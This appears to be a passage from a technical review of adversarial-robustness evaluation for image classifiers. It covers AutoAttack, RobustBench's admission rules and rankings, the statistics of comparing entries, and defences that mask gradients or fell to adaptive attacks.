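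The last two rows show why AutoAttack needs all four attacks. Under bilateral adversarial training, no single attack lowered accuracy below 29.10%, but different attacks succeeded on different images, and together they lowered it to 26.93%. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its output change abruptly. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, while Square lowered its accuracy more than either version of APGD.

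### The test on published defences

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of these networks, 49 were deterministic, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them. The median reduction was about four percentage points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The largest reduction was on MNIST, where a network with a claimed robust accuracy of 64.25% scored 0.00%.

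The one exception was a network for which AutoAttack measured 52.84% robust accuracy and the original paper reported 52.81%. The original evaluation used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

The test also changed the ranking of the defences. One network with a claimed score of 68.7% fell to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the plain adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Some researchers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not provide their models. Some papers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few of the networks themselves. The attacks may therefore not explain every small difference between claimed and measured scores, but these limits could not explain drops of 30 points.

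No single attack would have been enough. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, and the robust accuracy it measured was always less than 12 percentage points above the lowest value any attack found on the same network. This gap reached 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

Researchers soon began to run AutoAttack on their own defences. Until 2021, Croce and Hein (2020) kept a list of CIFAR-10 results under l-infinity attacks in *AutoAttack*, the notes that accompany their code. In seven of the 44 entries, the robust accuracy reported in the defence's paper equals the AutoAttack score to the hundredth of a point. Some reported figures were still wrong, including that of a 2020 network which had a reported accuracy of 71.22% but scored 1.35% under AutoAttack.

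### Warnings and randomized models

A fixed test can still give a score that is too high, so Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the code in September 2021. The program prints a warning in these cases:

- The network gives different outputs when it processes the same image again.
- It outputs probabilities instead of logits, so the DLR loss no longer has the invariance it was designed for.
- The gradient is exactly zero for some images at the start of an attack.
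- The network computes gradients while making a prediction, which suggests that it solves an optimization problem for each image.
- Square succeeds on images that survived the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking.

When AutoAttack gives a warning, the score it reports can still be too high. For example, Square did much better than the gradient attacks on the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack put the network's robust accuracy at 18.50%, but when Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many tries and ten restarts, Square alone reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. A score without a warning can also be too high, and adaptive attacks later overturned some defences' high AutoAttack scores.

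Models with a random component need a different procedure, because an image that fools the network once may not fool it again. Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for these models computes the gradient 20 times at each step and uses the average, which is called expectation over transformation. It runs only untargeted APGD, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR. FAB is unsuitable because it stops at or just past the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the right answer. Cross-entropy works well because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class even after the first mistake.

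Croce and Hein's original tests included nine evaluations of randomized models from three papers, and the attacks included a modified version of Square. All nine scores were lower than claimed, seven by more than 10 points, and one model fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. The version in the code omits Square, so a randomized model that also masks its gradients could score too high. Adding a gradient-free attack may not solve this, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that such attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles.

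### What else changes the number

Papers may report robust accuracy from different versions of AutoAttack. In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted forms of APGD-DLR and FAB with the targeted ones, so earlier scores are not quite comparable with later ones. Another version, AutoAttack+, takes more compute because it runs both forms and restarts the untargeted attacks five times.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined AutoAttack's gradient attacks with MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately towards each wrong class t with the loss z_t − z_y and succeeds if any run does. AutoAttack's targeted APGD works in much the same way, which helps explain why the combined attack and the standard AutoAttack differed by no more than 0.06 points on their CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, the standard AutoAttack was stronger. It lowered the measured robust accuracy of their best network from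 37.70% to 36.88%, and that of the network trained without extra images from 30.67% to 30.03%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack. If the gap stays the same at that level, the ceiling under AutoAttack would be closer to 89%.

Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that this makes scores about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' record network scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%.

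Sampling may account for some of that difference, because a random sample of 2,500 test images can easily give a score 0.8 points above or below the full set. On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million EDM images scored 42.7% on both the shortened and full tests. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a stem scored 48.1% on the shortened test, below the 49.5% they had measured. Wang drew a separate sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, so the choice of images probably affected that score more than the weaker attack did.

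Wang used the shortened test to compare networks with and without a new final layer. The layer raised the record network's score from 74.1% to 76.4%, but both figures come from the shortened test, so the 76.4% isn't comparable with RobustBench scores. The shortcut may also favour the new layer because, as Wang acknowledges, the layer makes the network's output discontinuous and hides useful gradients. Wang added attacks on smoother substitute models to deal with this, but 40 steps may still be too few for such a network, even if they are enough for an ordinary one.

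### Cheaper and stronger attacks

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (*Less is More?*, 2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images at 8/255, adding the attacks one by one. The table shows the share of images each network got wrong at each step.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Plus targeted APGD | Plus FAB | Plus Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
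| WRN-28-10, trained with generated images | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-18, trained with generated images | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12, a vision transformer | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 with masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

On the three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square together found at most one more adversarial example in 1,000 images. They also took most of the time. For the WRN-28-10, the two versions of APGD finished in 556 seconds, while the full sequence took 2,449 seconds. Random starting points and averaged gradients made almost no difference to the final result on these networks. Melis and colleagues concluded that FAB and Square are not worth the extra computation on networks that do not mask gradients.

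But a tester may not know in advance whether a new defence masks gradients, and on the network that did, Square raised the error rate by about 11 points. A sample of 1,000 images also can't show effects of a few hundredths of a point. A sensible compromise would be to use only APGD while developing a defence and run all four attacks before publishing a score.

Attacks simpler than AutoAttack may be enough to compare very different networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used FGSM and PGD to compare 326 ImageNet models, and reports that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Many of these models had no adversarial training, so the differences between them were large. But leading entries on a robustness ranking can be less than a percentage point apart, and PGD alone could easily put them in the wrong order.

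Liu and colleagues tried to make the standard test faster and stronger with Adaptive Auto Attack, which stops early on images that seem hard to attack and uses its steps on the others. They tested it on nearly 50 defences and report lower robust accuracy than existing methods found in every case, with about a tenth as many steps on average. The method also won a 2021 competition for attacks on defended models, ahead of 1,680 other teams. The ablation by Melis and colleagues compared only AutoAttack's own parts, so it does not rule out similar reductions for the newer networks trained on generated images.

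## RobustBench's rules, its rankings and how to compare entries

AutoAttack tests every network the same way, but a ranking also needs entry rules and someone to keep it up to date. Two competitions in 2017 and 2018 closed on fixed dates, so they covered only the defences that existed by then. RobustML, a website that collects robustness claims, ran no attacks itself and relied on volunteers, who seldom sent in results. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 as an open-ended ranking. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, and anyone may then submit a stronger attack on that entry.

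RobustBench ranks networks under l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and under l2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Other rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

To enter a network in RobustBench, its developers must have a public paper and submit the trained weights, which they may ask the maintainers not to publish. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on the network themselves. They accept a network without its weights only temporarily, and mark its score as unverified.

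Anyone can load most of the listed networks from a public library, the Model Zoo, with two lines of code. The library is partly meant to let researchers test new attacks on more networks. They used to test them mainly on the public networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the two best attacks eventually differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images, and a lead that small could come from tuning the attack to that network.

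### Three rules for admission

RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier because AutoAttack may fail on them even when they are not robust.

The first rule is that a network must generally have useful, non-zero gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient attacks have no direction to follow. But the levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 can move most values to a neighbouring level. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The right replacement depends on the defence, so BPDA is hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients.

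Second, the network must always give the same output for the same image. Attackers can average gradients over many runs to counter random defences, but this isn't always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because whether an image counts as robust depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a network classifies an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one mistake.

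The third rule bans optimization loops at inference, which some defences use to adjust each image over many steps before classifying it. An attacker has to work back through all of those steps to find the gradient, which takes a great deal of computation or fails numerically. Testing such defences usually requires attacks with hand-designed losses.

These rules make scores more comparable, but they also bias the ranking because they exclude defences that could be robust. Croce and colleagues accept this bias to keep the scores reliable, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a dependable standard test for the excluded defences.

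### AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy

Each entry has a clean accuracy, an AutoAttack accuracy and a best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to it, and RobustBench sorts the table by that figure.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 l-infinity table on RobustBench listed 98 robust networks, and 16 of them had a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy. For 11 of the 16, the difference was at most 0.13 points and came from the extra attack that Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues had run on their own networks. The other five had larger differences:

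| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Marked as possibly unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | No |
| MeanSparse on a redesigned WRN-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | No |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble of two networks | 70.08% | 69.71% | No |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes |

Attacks with BPDA lowered the scores of MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The stable neural ODE ranks 16th by best known accuracy, but would rank fifth if the table were sorted by AutoAttack accuracy.

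For the remaining 82 networks the two columns agree. That could mean that stronger attacks failed, or that nobody submitted any.

The column for possible unreliability uses AutoAttack's check for gradient masking. An entry gets a mark if Square lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues based this threshold on the k-winners-take-all network. The mark is useful when present, but it appears on only two of the five entries in the table above. Another 31 entries, mostly older, have "Unknown" in this column.

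One entry, unusually, also has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. It is a small five-layer network trained to make its robustness provable, and the proofs cover 32.24% of the test images. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 points. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so this close match is little evidence of how accurate AutoAttack is on the leading networks.

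### What "extra data" leaves out

The table also marks entries trained with extra data because, as Croce and colleagues explain, such data gives a clear advantage in clean and robust accuracy. Twenty-six of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries have this mark. The mark covers the networks trained on Tiny Images photographs and some that started from weights pretrained on other datasets.

The label does not cover synthetic images. The notes on 22 entries list additional synthetic images, from one million to 300 million, but none of these entries is marked. They include Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network, trained on 300 million. The same was true in an older copy of the table that Carlini used as a test question for a language model. The top entry in that copy, a WRN-70-16 redesigned by Peng and colleagues, used 50 million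 synthetic images and had no mark.

A reasonable argument for this is that the generators learned from the CIFAR-10 training images alone, so no outside photographs entered the training. But the stated reason for the mark is that extra data gives an advantage, and generated images do too. A reader who skips the marked entries to find the best network trained on only the 50,000 original images would arrive at 73.71%, but the highest entry with neither a mark nor a note about synthetic images is in 38th place, with 58.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% with CutMix and no new images, but the table does not include that network.

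The label is also applied inconsistently. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 doesn't have it, but the same network with MeanSparse added does, although the note on that entry mentions no new data. The notes under each title are a better guide than the label.

### The leading entries and what is missing

Bunzel counted 186 robust networks in the four main rankings in July 2026. The next table gives the highest score in each ranking by AutoAttack accuracy and by best known accuracy.

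| Ranking | Networks | Highest AutoAttack accuracy | Highest best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 75.28%, MeanSparse WRN-94-16 | 73.71%, WRN-94-16 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 87.28%, MeanSparse WRN-70-16 | 84.97%, WRN-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 44.78%, MeanSparse WRN-70-16 | 42.66%, WRN-70-16 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 62.12%, MeanSparse Swin-L | 59.68%, Swin-L |

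Bunzel calls the MeanSparse network with 75.28% accuracy the most robust on CIFAR-10, but that figure is its AutoAttack accuracy. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in all four rankings but isn't first by best known accuracy in any of them. On CIFAR-100, for example, RobustBench ranks Wang and colleagues' network first with 42.66% and MeanSparse second with 42.25%.

No entry is more recent than 2024, so the rankings no longer show the best published results. On CIFAR-10, they lack Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 from 2025, which reached 74.97%, and the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues aligned with a diffusion model in 2026, which reached 72.03%. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where AdvXL and the 2025 network trained with synthetic images both score over 11 points above the listed leader. The networks' makers reported these scores, and the RobustBench maintainers have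 not confirmed them. The rankings include only submitted networks, so the absence of these scores does not suggest that they are wrong.

### The record since 2017

The table below shows the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over time. It uses RobustBench's best known accuracies for every row except the last, and omits a few small improvements from 2020.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Training images | Network |
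|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | CIFAR-10 only | WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 53.08% | CIFAR-10 only | WRN-34-10, TRADES |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Plus 500,000 Tiny Images | WRN-28-10, Carmon and colleagues |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Plus Tiny Images | WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Plus 500,000 Tiny Images | WRN-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Plus 50 million synthetic | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues |
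| 2023 | 71.07% | Plus 50 million synthetic | Redesigned WRN-70-16, Peng and colleagues |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Plus 300 million synthetic | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2025 | 74.97% (not listed) | Plus 50 million synthetic | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and 2020, but only about eight in the next four years. In a copy of the site from late 2020, when RobustBench listed 45 robust networks on CIFAR-10, the 65.87% network already ranked first.

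The rows before 2020 show later AutoAttack scores, which are lower than the figures in the original papers.

### How large a lead has to be

A robust accuracy is a proportion of test images, so chance affects it in the same way as an opinion poll. With a true accuracy p and n test images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% on 10,000 images this is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 points

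On another 10,000 images of the same kind, the network would usually score within about 0.9 points of its true accuracy. On ImageNet, with only 5,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The two leading networks there score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Croce and colleagues warn that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly with the software version.

On CIFAR-10, the redesigned WRN-70-16 scores 71.07% and the ordinary one 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. If the two networks had been tested on separate test sets, the standard error of the gap would be 0.64 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.38 points.

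But both networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Let b be the number that only the redesigned network gets right under attack, and c the number that only the ordinary one gets right. The lead is b − c, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c). If the networks disagree on 1,000 images, for example, then b = 519 and c = 481, and the lead of 38 has a standard error of about 32. McNemar's test is based on this idea.

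| Images on which the networks disagree | Standard error of the gap | Size of the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.17 points | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 1.2 |
| 1,776 | 0.42 points | 0.9 |
| 4,128 (as if their errors were unrelated) | 0.64 points | 0.6 |

By the usual standard of about two standard errors, the 38-image lead is convincing only if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 380 images. That seems unlikely. Rebuffi and colleagues' three snapshots from a single training run made an average of 888 errors each that the other two did not, so even they disagreed in pairs on roughly 1,776 images or more. Networks trained on far more images may agree more often, so someone would have to count the disagreements. The rankings give only totals, but both networks are in the Model Zoo, so anyone with the computing time could attack them and compare the results image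 by image.

Even a paired test compares only two particular trained networks. To judge whether one training method is better than another, we also need to know how much the score varies with the random seed. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 with ten seeds and got 54.44%, with a spread of 0.39 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so the seeds alone could easily produce a 0.38-point lead. Those runs used no extra data, though. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.12 points when training with generated images, which would make a 0.38-point difference between two runs fairly unusual.

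The redesigned network may well be slightly better, but a single run of each isn't enough to show it. The 3.0-point gap between Wang and colleagues' network and the WRN-94-16 is more conclusive, at almost five standard errors even without pairing. Among the top ten CIFAR-10 entries, only one network leads the next by more than 1.3 points, roughly the smallest gap that would be statistically significant without pairing.

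### Comparing like with like

A large, statistically secure lead doesn't show what caused it, because neighbouring entries often differ in data, computing power, architecture and training method at once. Some pairs are much easier to interpret. For example, the WRN-34-10 from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) and the one from Mądry and colleagues have the same architecture and were both trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

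| Main difference | What stays the same | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2017 and 2022 | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 only | 44.04% → 58.04% | 14.0 |
| 100 million DDPM images and longer training | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% → 66.10% | 9.0 |
| Images from EDM instead of DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 66.10% → 70.69% | 4.6 |
| Larger network and more images | EDM images and training method | 67.31% → 70.69% | 3.4 |
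| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss | WRN-28-10, 20 million EDM images | 67.31% → 67.73% | 0.4 |
| Redesigned architecture | 50 million EDM images | 70.69% → 71.07% | 0.4 |

The largest gain in the table, 14 points, came from better training methods, including simple changes such as stopping early, on the same architecture and photographs. The two newer changes at the bottom add less than half a point each once the images and approximate network size are fixed. A model with a new loss or architecture can therefore rank high mainly because it was trained on Wang and colleagues' images.

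These gains cannot be added together, because the value of each change depends on the others. CutMix, for instance, stopped helping once generated images were plentiful. Several rows also reflect more than one change. The switch from DDPM to EDM changed how the images were labelled, and in the fourth row the WRN-28-10 used 20 million images while the WRN-70-16 used 50 million.

The rankings have no column for training compute, although longer training alone can raise a score. Few comparisons use equal compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' test of a WRN-82-8 against the WRN-70-16 did, but the two models were trained on images from different generators.

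A matched comparison of two methods would therefore use the same architecture, image files and share of original images in each batch. Training length, batch size, the number of attack steps and weight averaging should also match. Both methods need equal tuning, because old settings can put a new loss at a disadvantage, while carefully tuning only the new method favours it. Settings and the final checkpoint should be chosen using validation images, as Wang and colleagues did, and each method needs several seeds. Both should be tested with the same version of AutoAttack on the same test images, and the results should be compared in pairs.

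The attacker's budget has to match as well. Seven CIFAR-10 entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255 (0.0314), which makes the attack very slightly weaker.

RobustBench ranks entries only by robust accuracy, but clean accuracy also matters when comparing them. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' network ranks one place higher, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer MixedNUTS.

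### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks usually compare clean accuracy with that of earlier robust networks, so readers rarely see how far it falls below an ordinary network's. Bunzel compared all 186 networks with several ordinary references, including the best ordinary network on each dataset and, where possible, one with the same architecture. The gaps below are in percentage points. The last column uses only exact architecture matches, with the number of robust networks in brackets.

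| Ranking | Best ordinary model | Average gap to it, all entries | Average gap to it, ten most robust | Average gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 99.50% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 96.08% | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 91.00% | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 (30) |

The gap to the best ordinary model is the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier. It overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models also have different architectures and often far more training data. The 91.00% on ImageNet, for instance, comes from CoCa, which was trained on huge collections of captioned images. Bunzel's list of models without extra data still has that 91.00% at the top, so the filter evidently does not work well.

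Comparing networks of the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel had exact matches for only 90 of the networks and used substitutes for another 94. For example, Bunzel compared the WRN-70-16 with a much smaller WRN-40-8 that has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This makes the robust network look better than it should, and under l2 attacks one WRN-70-16 appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

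For CIFAR-100, Bunzel seems to have mistakenly used a CIFAR-10 accuracy for some of the substitutes. The MeanSparse WRN-70-16 has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. That would put the counterpart at 95.34%, the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same reference figure. The published average gap of 17.5 points for matched architectures on CIFAR-100 is therefore too high, and the 14.0-point average from ten exact matches is safer.

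Some of the figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of at most 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. In another, the ordinary reference for ImageNet is 93.58%, which is higher than the best ordinary model in the tables. The tables are the better source because their clean accuracies match RobustBench's.

Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the clean accuracy of an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but the one that RobustBench lists has 94.78%. Wang and colleagues' robust WRN-28-10 has 92.44%, which is 3.6 points below the first figure and 2.3 below the second. Carmon and colleagues matched the data as well as the architecture. They trained a WRN-28-10 with and without adversarial training on the same half million extra images, and adversarial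 training lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

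## Defences whose reported robustness did not hold up or is in doubt

Adversarial training takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have kept looking for alternatives. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that later analyses have shown more than thirty of the resulting peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The most common reason is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail on the defended network even though adversarial examples still exist.

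### How a defence hides its gradients

For each pixel value, a gradient attack needs to know whether raising or lowering it will increase the loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can spoil this information:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable. The gradient is then missing or wrong.
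- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence randomly changes the network or the image before each prediction, so a gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence runs a network many times, using each output as the next input. The gradient is then a product with one factor for each pass. If each of 100 passes shrinks it by a fifth, only about 2 parts in 10 billion remain. If each pass enlarges it by a fifth, it grows about 80 million times.

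These categories come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Of the 13 defence papers accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, they tested the nine that assumed a white-box attacker and offered no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Under each paper's own threat model, their attacks lowered the accuracy of six of these seven to about 0% and partly broke the other. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

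### What an adaptive attack does

An attacker designs an adaptive attack by studying the defence, finding the part that makes ordinary attacks fail and working around it. The attacker can use BPDA against a rounding step and averaged gradients against a randomised defence. If the defence uses a long loop, the attacker can sometimes search over other variables that produce the same images without the loop.

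The attacker uses these changes only to search for an image, then tests that image on the unmodified defence. If the defence mislabels it, the image is an adversarial example, even if the approximation used to find it was crude.

By 2020, many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had developers who had tried to run such attacks, and circumvented every one. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, several of these models had almost no accuracy under the new attacks, although their accuracy under AutoAttack had been higher.

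The earlier tests had been adaptive but incomplete. A failed attack doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and someone who has just built the defence has little reason to keep trying to break it. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of their strategies worked on more than one defence, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. This also limits AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every network.

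### A front end that defeats gradient attacks

*A Curious Case* shows that a fixed set of attacks can fail badly on a network that looks ordinary. The researchers put a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the data at a tiny learning rate. The front end has no rounding or randomness, and it includes a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through a network.

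An ordinary ResNet-18 behind the front end had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91% on clean images and 88% under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered accuracy only to 75%. But the front end barely changes the image, so an attacker can ignore it and use the classifier's gradient. This attack lowered accuracy to 0%.

Square, the AutoAttack component that needs no gradients, also worked against this model, lowering its accuracy to 1%. It was less effective when the classifier behind the front end had been adversarially trained. The next table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The ensembles contain three models and choose one at random for each prediction. For the last column, the researchers attacked the classifier alone and then tested the full model on the resulting images.

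| Model with front end | Budget used in training | Clean | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After Square as well | Attack on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

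The random ensemble's score of 90.8% would be far above that of every network on RobustBench, although its true robust accuracy is probably below 20%. RobustBench does not accept random models, but the single models are deterministic, and AutoAttack overestimated their robust accuracy by 26 and 17 points. RobustBench would at least have marked their scores as possibly unreliable, because the Square attack lowered them so much after the gradient attacks.

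The models trained at 8/255 kept about 44% accuracy even under the attack that ignores the front end. This robustness presumably comes from adversarially training the classifier, and the front end only made it look larger.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of models that masked their gradients, and by much more when the models were also random. Randomness alone does not explain the failure. The researchers also built random ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. When the members were trained at 8/255, the ensemble had 64% accuracy under plain PGD, although its members averaged only 52% when attacked separately. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over many runs, lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 47%.

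Three signs pointed to masking in the front-end models. First, their accuracy stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets an attacker replace the whole image. Second, gradient-free attacks did better than gradient-based ones, whereas a normal adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 62% accuracy under a gradient-free version of PGD and 53% under the usual one. Third, ignoring the front end made the attack much stronger. The first two checks require no knowledge of how a defence works, so anyone proposing a new one can easily run them.

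### When the gradient points the wrong way

An attack can also fail when every gradient is correct and of normal size. Losses such as DLR depend on the difference between two logits, so an attacker can raise the loss by lowering the correct class's logit or by raising a wrong class's logit. If lowering the correct logit has the stronger effect near the original image, the attack moves in that direction, even if raising the wrong one would eventually make the model misclassify the image.

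For example, suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 and the attacker may move one pixel value up or down by at most one unit. Raising the value lowers the correct logit at a rate of 4 and the wrong logit at a rate of 2, so the lead shrinks. But the correct logit stops changing after 0.2 units in either direction. At that point the lead is 0.6, and raising the value further makes the lead grow again, so the attack gets stuck. Lowering the value first widens the lead to 1.4, but after the full unit the lead is −0.2 and the network misclassifies the image.

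*Imbalanced Gradients* (2024) calls this situation a subtle cause of overestimated robustness. An attacker can overcome it by first using only the wrong class's logit, then switching to the full loss. AutoAttack uses several losses and targets nine wrong classes, which makes it less likely, but still possible, for it to get stuck this way.

### Removing the attack with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can also serve as a defence at prediction time. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, hoping to remove the attack with it. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image, so the defender doesn't have to train a robust network.

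Purification has two of the problems that Athalye and colleagues describe. Its noise makes gradients random, and its repeated denoising steps make them hard to compute. An attacker who uses too few random runs, or a poor approximation of the denoising steps, will overestimate its robustness. Huang and colleagues report that later adaptive attacks overcame its reliance on randomness. Purification also makes every prediction much slower.

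Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a method that Yagoda and colleagues published in 2025 and that needs less computation. This method trains a simple classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model and also relies on random noise during prediction. Its robust accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged gradients over that noise.

These failures do not affect classifiers trained on images generated by a diffusion model. They use the diffusion model only to make training data, so an attacker faces an ordinary classifier with no random steps.

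### A disputed attack on an ensemble

An evaluation that breaks a defence can also contain mistakes. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed combining a network's predictions across several resolutions of the same image. Other researchers then reported that adaptive attacks broke the defence. Fort replied in his 2025 note on implementation errors that these researchers' code had let the changes to the images exceed the 8/255 limit.

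An image outside the perturbation budget does not count as an adversarial example, so an attack that exceeds the budget can make a defence look weaker than it is. Finding this error does not prove the original robustness claim, which would take a new test with the same adaptive attack kept within the budget. Anyone with the attacked images can easily check the budget by subtracting the originals and looking at the largest difference.

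### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is a harder case because it starts from networks that are already robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a simple operation before each activation function of a network that has finished adversarial training. For each channel of features, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. A feature value a then becomes

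μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and stays a otherwise

Here α sets the width of the band around the mean. With μ = 0.2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value between −0.05 and 0.45 becomes 0.2. The idea is that small variations around the mean give the network little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. The network's weights do not change, and collecting the statistics for a WRN-70-16 took less than two minutes.

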